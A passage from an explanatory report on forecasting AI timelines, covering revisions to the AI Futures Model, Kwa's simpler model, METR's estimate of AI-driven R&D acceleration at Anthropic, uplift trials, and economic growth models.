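| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute now limits progress | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of the rest came from correcting the causal model. The old model had inadvertently assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In the terms of the last section, it had set β to zero, so ideas never became harder to find.

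The model keeps the faster-than-exponential curve, now expressed as a "doubling difficulty growth factor". A factor of 1 means that every doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. At 0.92, each doubling takes an increase 8% smaller than the one before. Replacing the faster curve with a plain exponential moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed a four-month doubling time. METR found that changing this factor alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A reader who doesn't accept that long tasks become progressively easier for AI has little reason to accept the model's early dates.

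The stage after full automation is even less certain. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings became faster instead. Growing compute and better coding also speed up research in the full model, so the transition could still be fast even if taste alone would produce slowing progress. Kokotajlo said he didn't trust the model very much on when the automated coder would arrive, and trusted it even less on this stage.

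The forecasters also adjust their models' results by judgement. In December, Kokotajlo added a year to his model's date for an automated coder, mainly out of caution. Lifland added more than a year, partly because his model didn't account for a shortage of training data and partly because any model may contain undiscovered mistakes. The date a forecaster gives in an interview may therefore differ from the model's date.

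### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a version with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He left out time horizons altogether, because he considers them too poorly defined to settle the difficulty factor. The model predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, from two equations:

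dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = σ(k × (ln(A × C) − ln H))

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute and L is human labour. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the second equation, σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons, H is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and k sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

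A simplified calculation by Kwa shows what determines the date. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could automate 25% to 50% of the tasks, that efficiency was growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, and that 1/k was between 1.5 and 4.2.

1. Take 37.5% as the starting share. Going from there to 99% raises ln(f / (1 − f)) from −0.51 to 4.60, an increase of 5.11.
2. With 1/k in the middle of its range, at 2.85, the logarithm of effective compute must rise by 5.11 × 2.85, or 14.6. That is about a two-million-fold increase.
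3. Effective compute is growing 5 × 2.6, or 13-fold, a year. At a constant rate, a two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, which gives September 2031.

The same calculation gives the beginning of 2029 if 1/k is 1.5, and the spring of 2034 if it is 4.2. In the full model, AI speeds up research, but ideas also become harder to find, and staff and compute grow more slowly after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032.

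Kwa's sensitivity analysis also found that k and β had much larger effects than the other parameters. Even the relative importance of labour and compute made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moved the date to 2034. The date fell after 2036 only with both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

Several of Kwa's assumptions delay the date, including that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially and that AI never automates every task. The model is therefore useful evidence that a forecast of transformative AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model's most disputed assumption, but weaker evidence that the forecast is right. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and took the parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, so it agrees with those models partly because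 it shares their inputs. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested against the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. His own model would be a poor test of whether progress will hit a wall, because it takes future growth in compute and staff as given. Someone who expects a much deeper slowdown after 2028 than Kwa does would need to change those inputs before using his date.

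### Why the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times between April and November. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was new data from METR, which had published its enlarged task set and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

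Judgement also contributed to Kokotajlo's change. He was impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, though there was no measurement showing that one year was the right requirement. Lowering it removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of his change at a doubling time of four months, or less if each doubling is faster than the last.

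In August the AI Futures Project tried to reduce its dependence on that choice by adding two other ways of estimating the capability an automated coder needs, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. The group prefers uplift because the uplift an automated coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would have.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra productivity, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, its doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20x. The extra productivity then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32x adds less than four months. The starting point matters more, since starting at 1.04x, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound for current uplift, would move the date to 2030.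 The new method therefore replaces a very uncertain threshold with an uncertain measurement, which is an improvement because better studies can reduce the uncertainty in the measurement.

The revenue method used the past relationship between capability and sales, in which revenue rose tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three, and the methods shared much of the same model. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The agreement is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend entirely on time horizons, but it is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Overall, the August changes made the dates only slightly earlier.

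The November revision was much larger. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

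They reached these dates using several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in its parameters. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI automates gave late 2027, and extrapolating the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the AI Futures Model after the team discarded every simulation that didn't match a 1.7x speed-up in November. The date was later when they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May.

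Discarding simulations that don't match new evidence is sensible if the model is broadly right and only its parameters were uncertain. But a result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model leaves something out. The few simulations that matched could then have done so for the wrong reasons, and they would be a poor guide to 2027. The team looked for an explanation of its error and reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, although most of them ignore any further acceleration and some rely on staff's reports of their own productivity.

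All of the November dates also depend heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3x and 3x. If AI caused 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution was between 1.2x and 2.4x, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much closer to the model's prediction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's records of real work that AI Futures' forecasts are far too fast, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic. So the two sides use different measures and are partly describing different companies.

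Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the new evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. If he is right, some of the November change was a late response to evidence that was already available.

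The table summarises the revisions. The milestones differ between rows, so the dates don't form a single series. The December change includes some of the earlier corrections.

| Revision | Effect on the forecast | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the *AI 2027* model, 2025 | Superhuman coder: August 2027 to November 2029 (Lifland's settings) | Modelling errors |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder: 3¼ to 5 years later | Mostly modelling |
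| April 2026 | Automated coder: about 1½ years earlier | New data, plus a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: slightly earlier | New methods and updated estimates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2030 to 2027 (Lifland) | Mostly METR's new estimate |

The authors moved their forecasts later when they corrected their account of how progress works, and earlier when AI improved faster than they expected. Before quoting an older date from this group, it helps to check which corrections and data it includes.

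### A checklist for any dated model

1. Write down the exact milestone and any conditions, such as the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.
2. Find the capability level that counts as reaching the milestone, then see how far the date moves if the true requirement is ten times higher.
3. Replace any built-in acceleration with steady exponential growth. If the date moves by many years, the forecast depends on the argument for acceleration more than on the measured trend.
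4. Look for parameters without a range, and check whether the ranges for the others come from measurements or from the forecaster's judgement.
5. Run the model backwards and compare the result with what happened.
6. Check that the published graphs and fitted curves come from the calculation that produces the date.
7. If several methods agree, look for data, assumptions and people they have in common.
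8. When the date changes, ask how much of the change came from new data, how much from corrections to the model and how much from judgement.

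## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

The November 2026 forecasts depend on METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at one company. METR drew on benchmark scores, interviews, surveys and records of work, and these kinds of evidence differ in what they can show.

Randomised trials are the best evidence that AI causes a speed-up. When researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, little else should differ between the two groups. But the published trials cover individuals, not whole companies. For a company, the most direct evidence is the trend in its models' benchmark scores, which shows how fast the models improve but not why. Counts of code or experiments are less useful, because staff can produce more of both without learning more. Surveys are the weakest evidence, since people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

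| Evidence, strongest first for showing cause | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI makes people faster at particular tasks | Covers few people and a narrow range of work |
| Trend in internal benchmark scores | How fast a company's models improve on testable tasks | Other causes can produce the same trend |
| Count of code or experiments | How much more staff produce | The extra output may be worth little |
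| Survey | How much faster staff feel | People misjudge their own speed |

### Individual uplift, code volume and the rate of progress

Suppose a researcher spends one day programming an experiment and then waits three days for the result. AI that does the programming eight times as fast cuts the total from four days to about three, so results arrive only 1.28 times as fast. The researcher can use the spare time to start more experiments if there are enough chips to run them. But a company that runs eight times as many experiments won't improve its models eight times as fast, because it will already have tried its most promising ideas.

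The 2026 figures for Anthropic differ by about this much. Staff estimated in October that AI made them 12x faster at their own work. The company merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9x as fast as before. These figures can all be right, because the first measures individual uplift, the second code volume and the third the company's rate of progress. The 12x figure is therefore not an estimate of how much AI has accelerated AI research.

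### Randomised trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about the much stronger tools that followed. But the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys, because they got even the direction of the effect wrong for work they had just done.

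A larger trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers now took 18% less time (1.22 times as fast) and the new ones took 4% less (1.04 times as fast), but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. When METR published these results in February 2026, it warned that they were unreliable estimates of the true effect.

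Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which complicated the study. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and four and a half with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 38, a saving of 37%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

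Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers further. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken them. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but the trial can't show by how much.

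One way to avoid the selection problem is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

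This design avoids the problems that spoiled the earlier trial, because nobody had to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit. It is also closer to the work of an AI company. However, the 1.8x uplift is relative to working with Opus 4.6, so the uplift over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helped. The pilot used a single task with a metric to improve, which is the kind of work that suits AI best. The result is good evidence that newer models help more with such work, but a poor basis for estimating how much faster a whole research programme runs.

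### What surveys can add

METR had criticised Anthropic's staff surveys well before its November assessment. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The polls behind the 12x figure were even weaker evidence, because staff voted with emoji on Slack.

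Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger, at first largely endorsed METR's November findings but later doubted that AI made researchers anywhere near 12x faster. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he describes using AI to write a review of METR's assessment in eight hours, when it would have taken him a full working week without AI. He might have reported this 5x speed-up in a survey, although it applied to one burst of writing and not to his work in general. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, because people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

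OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. He calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3x for each researcher.

The headcount figures are consistent with a rule that making everyone n times faster is worth as much as having n² times as many staff, because additional people partly duplicate each other's work. A full team is 1.67 times the size of one with 60% of the staff, and the square root of 1.67 is about 1.3. If AI made everyone 7x faster, that would be worth as much as having 49 times as many staff, and Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

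This question is better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with resources whose value they know. But GPT-5.2 could already help with research, so the 1.3x excludes any speedup researchers had gained by then. The answers also come from a different company, and respondents may be no better at imagining a team 40% smaller than at imagining work without AI. These answers are a reason to lower an estimate of uplift, but they don't establish that it is 1.3x.

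### What merged code can show

In a June 2026 post on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported the eightfold rise in merged code and that Claude wrote over 80% of that code in May. The share written by AI is by itself weak evidence of research speed, since a person may still spend hours deciding what to write and checking the result. The rise in the total is more informative. Kwa (2026) argues that it implies an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, if the new code is as concise and as good as the old.

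How much extra code speeds up research depends on how well it can substitute for other inputs. If 1% more code yields a third of 1% more research, then eight times as much code yields twice as much research, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and research rises only 1.6x. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the quality of the code, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even a correct uplift figure would measure how much more researchers produce, not how much faster models improve.

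### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of these questions at any AI company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and attributions of progress to particular staff, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

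The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace per year.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x, and most fit the data about equally well.

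When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, a 1.4x acceleration means that AI alone multiplies the pace by only 1.3, instead of the 1.7 behind the November forecasts.

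METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, better algorithms and data have to explain all of it, which makes the result more surprising. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, then for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, each year. With training compute still growing 4x, efficiency has to grow 28x a year instead of 3x. On a logarithmic scale, software progress would be about three times as fast as before. For scores to rise 1.4 times as fast, efficiency would need to grow about 8x a year, which is within the range of published estimates.

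METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, METR had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely to have just restated its earlier view.

The guess of 80% for AI's contribution applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. In METR's interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

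METR tentatively finds no bottleneck in sight but lists reasons it might have misjudged the acceleration. Its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. It could also be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

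Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify the findings that depended on redacted material, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should.

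The estimate still has some value despite the redactions, because METR had access that no outside critic had and kept control of its conclusions. But readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence mostly supports the 1.9x figure or mostly explains why the team disagreed about it. That is a good reason for a forecast to use METR's whole range, from 1.3x to 3x, instead of the doubling alone.

### Why the public trend looks steady

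Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable departure from its steady rise of 14 points a year, partly because METR's series includes unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them in July, August–September and September–October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, so its series runs ahead of any index that includes models only after public release.

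The published estimates follow this pattern. Infobae reports that the estimate rose from 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9x when METR added newer unreleased models. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and lasting, the public index should eventually show it too, unless the company holds back its best models.

Another difference is that Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, while METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's pace of progress with its own earlier pace. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, while the best public score rose steadily by 14 points a year. Anthropic's pace would have risen 1.9x, but the public trend would not change until Anthropic's released models overtook everyone else's.

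| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic's research with and without AI | Significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Anthropic's own estimate of its speed-up | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, before METR's assessment | AECI without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
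| METR, November 2026 | AECI with those models, before and after October 2025 | 1.9x |
| METR, November 2026 | The same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | Best public ECI score since September 2024 | A steady 14 points a year |

The August report and METR's assessment differ less than their headlines suggest. The public version of the report put the speedup from AI below 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the report's indicators. In the news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR says the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

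The exact number mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for automated research. Whether AI's effect was 1.9x or 2.1x makes little difference to a forecast, but it can determine whether a company says it has crossed such a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed it, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

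Naam also argues that each advance takes more resources than the last, so better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. If so, uplift could grow every year while the trend stayed straight. As evidence, he cites the slow growth in the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably.

The public index fits Naam's account well, but METR's series from Anthropic does not. Naam published his argument on 27 September, before METR's results came out. He noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. OpenAI's agents may be struggling with tasks that Anthropic's researchers do with AI's help. In that case, Naam's task data would be good evidence that AI can't yet work alone, but weaker evidence that it isn't speeding up the people who use it.

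### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. He expects that Anthropic's experimental compute grew faster than before. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since each chip yields more discoveries. The researcher who told METR about trying far more ideas would also have needed more compute to test them.

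To estimate the effect, he uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In this model, if experimental compute is at twice its trend level and everything else stays the same, capability progress is 1.24 times as fast. A 7x speed-up for every researcher makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, while the 1.3x speed-up that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey makes it 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The table combines these results, assuming that the effects multiply.

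| How much AI speeds up each researcher | Progress with experimental compute on trend | Progress with experimental compute at twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.4x |
| 7x | 1.6x | 2.0x |

The right-hand column nearly matches METR's estimates of 1.4x for all developers and 1.9x for Anthropic alone. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for about a third of the acceleration in the upper row and two thirds in the lower row, compared with METR's 80%. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be a little higher than 1.3x and thinks experimental compute mattered about as much as AI.

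Tadepalli's argument shows that METR's 80% is not the only reasonable reading, but not that it is wrong. The doubling of experimental compute is an assumption, and METR saw internal figures that he could not. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, whether to credit the chips or the AI is partly a matter of definition. For a forecast, the distinction matters most if chips become scarce. A company that can't buy more chips can keep its AI tools, but it loses the part of the acceleration that came from growing experimental compute.

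Tadepalli also considers Google's recovery evidence against a decisive role for AI uplift. He had dismissed Google as a contender, but its latest Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. Yet Google's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal models were the key to faster progress, a company without them should have fallen further behind. The evidence is suggestive at best because, as Tadepalli admits, Anthropic's lead may have grown in models it hasn't released.

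Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute would help resolve this. In a post on 5 November, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks". That analysis could help readers assess METR's estimate if it separates AI's contribution from growth in staff and experiments. It may not, because McCandlish defended the decision not to reveal exactly what drives the speed-up.

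### Help with research and research without people

Almost all of this evidence is about AI assisting researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly in this way, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on fully autonomous work, because people's time would otherwise limit how much research could speed up.

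Anthropic's figures on automation have risen quickly, but they come from different measures. In August 2025 its engineers reported that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The rise is probably real, since the share would still have grown to about 4% if the ratings overstated the September figure sixfold, but the level depends on what counts as leading.

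Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes these tasks is a poor measure of what the agents could do alone.

Kirgis and colleagues tested autonomous research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. Still, the result suggests that agents can be competent at engineering while lacking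 the judgement that makes research worth publishing, which counts of merged code don't measure.

The newest unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump, but even a lasting doubling is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. If AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1x to 2x in a year and then stopped becoming more helpful, progress would continue at 2x without speeding up further.

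## Getting from better AI to a changed economy

AI research could accelerate in a self-sustaining way and still leave most of the economy much as it is. That acceleration requires AI that is good at improving AI, but transforming the economy also requires AI that can do work such as treating patients, negotiating contracts and managing building sites. Forecasts that don't distinguish between the two omit a step that needs its own evidence.

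### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide what AI can do into narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Even a strong feedback loop may therefore not make broad capabilities accelerate, because that also depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them.

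Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once this year, twice next year and four times the year after. If every doubling adds 8 points to some measure of broad capability, broad progress accelerates from 8 points a year to 16 and then 32. If the gain per doubling halves each year, from 8 points to 4 and then 2, broad capability rises by a constant 8 points a year. If the gain falls faster still, broad progress slows even though AI research is accelerating.

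The gain per doubling could fall because data is scarce outside AI research. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so scaling might take AI past human researchers on such problems but not in work that leaves few records and has no clear score. The economists expect a narrow acceleration to reach software, mathematics and other work that a machine can check, and perhaps to produce new materials through computational chemistry, but they expect little change in messier fields.

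Even in programming, AI work that passes a test may not be useful. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

Tadepalli uses the distinction against the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. In that group's model, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything is another milestone in AI research, so anything that speeds up the research brings it closer. People with long timelines dispute this link because they think the last step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, and that Anthropic's faster progress is no evidence about those things. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a side.

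He is right about the link, though the evidence from Anthropic still matters for the final date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a superhuman AI researcher next year and, if it arrives, a 25% chance that broadly superhuman AI quickly follows, so the chance of both is 2.5%. If new evidence about only the first step raises the 10% to 40%, the 25% should stay the same, but the chance of both rises to 10%.

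The main reply is that an AI system that is good at research could find ways to learn everything else. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that discovers how to learn from few examples. If that system could also keep learning on the job, it could pick up a trade much as a new employee does. AI might also design practice environments for other fields, which people are only beginning to learn how to do.

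This makes a spillover plausible, but its timing is uncertain. Nobody knows how hard the missing algorithms are to find, and some knowledge takes a long time to acquire however well a system learns. Even an AI that can learn from a single example would have to wait ten years to find out whether a hip implant lasts ten years. Anyone who forecasts a transformed economy a year after AI research is automated has to explain how AI would acquire that kind of knowledge in a year.

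### Explosive growth

Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is technology. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. But an economy can only add to one of them by investing. It can turn part of its output into more machines, but not into more workers. With α at about a third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, so investment brings smaller and smaller gains, and lasting growth in income per person has to come from technology.

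If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, firms could add labour by buying more of them, as they now buy machines. Economists call such labour accumulable. Twice the output would then pay for twice the capital and labour, which would double output again. With fixed technology, the economy would grow exponentially at a steady rate set by how quickly machines can produce more machines. But a bigger economy could also run more AI researchers, and the better technology they develop would shorten the next doubling.

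Suppose a fully automated economy doubles in four years, and each doubling improves technology enough to make the next one 1.2 times as fast. The first four doublings would take 4, 3.3, 2.8 and 2.3 years, and infinitely many would take 24 years in total. Limits on land, energy and raw materials would stop this growth long before then. But the world economy, growing about 3% a year, now takes more than 23 years to double once.

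Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions for this kind of growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which also contains the main objection to it. If output still requires some tasks that people do, then fully automating the rest yields only a finite gain. This is the same bottleneck as the slow tenth of the research project described earlier, but for the whole economy.

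In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, meaning roughly ten times today's rate. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence isn't warranted. AI would meet that condition if it could do every job with ordinary human ability, but not if it were superhuman at AI research and could do nothing else.

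In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a related argument about science, that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's cognitive labour grows about 25x a year through better algorithms and more computation for training and running models.

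To illustrate their mechanism, suppose AI did as much research as all human researchers this year and 25 times as much next year. Total research effort, human and AI, would rise 13-fold. Even if researchers duplicated each other's work so much that ten times the effort yielded only three times the discoveries, the pace of discovery would rise 3.4-fold in the first year. If AI research grew 25-fold again, the pace would be up about 15-fold by the second year, which is more than the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

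The calculation has two weaknesses. It counts every improvement in chips and software toward AI's growth but leaves out the improvements in human researchers' own tools, so it exaggerates the difference in growth rates. It also starts when AI's research is as good as humanity's across all of science. Before then, a 25-fold increase in AI that can't run a clinical trial or build a telescope may add very little to research.

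### Acemoglu's small effect

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) reaches a very different estimate with a simple method. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. The gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

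1. AI could help with tasks that make up about 19.9% of the economy.
2. Using AI pays off within ten years for only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6%.
3. Where firms do use AI, it saves 27% of labour costs. Labour is about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 15.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu then lowers the result to 0.55%, because the early experiments covered easy tasks and he expects smaller savings on hard ones. His view has changed little since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably and to raise GDP by 1% or 1.5%.

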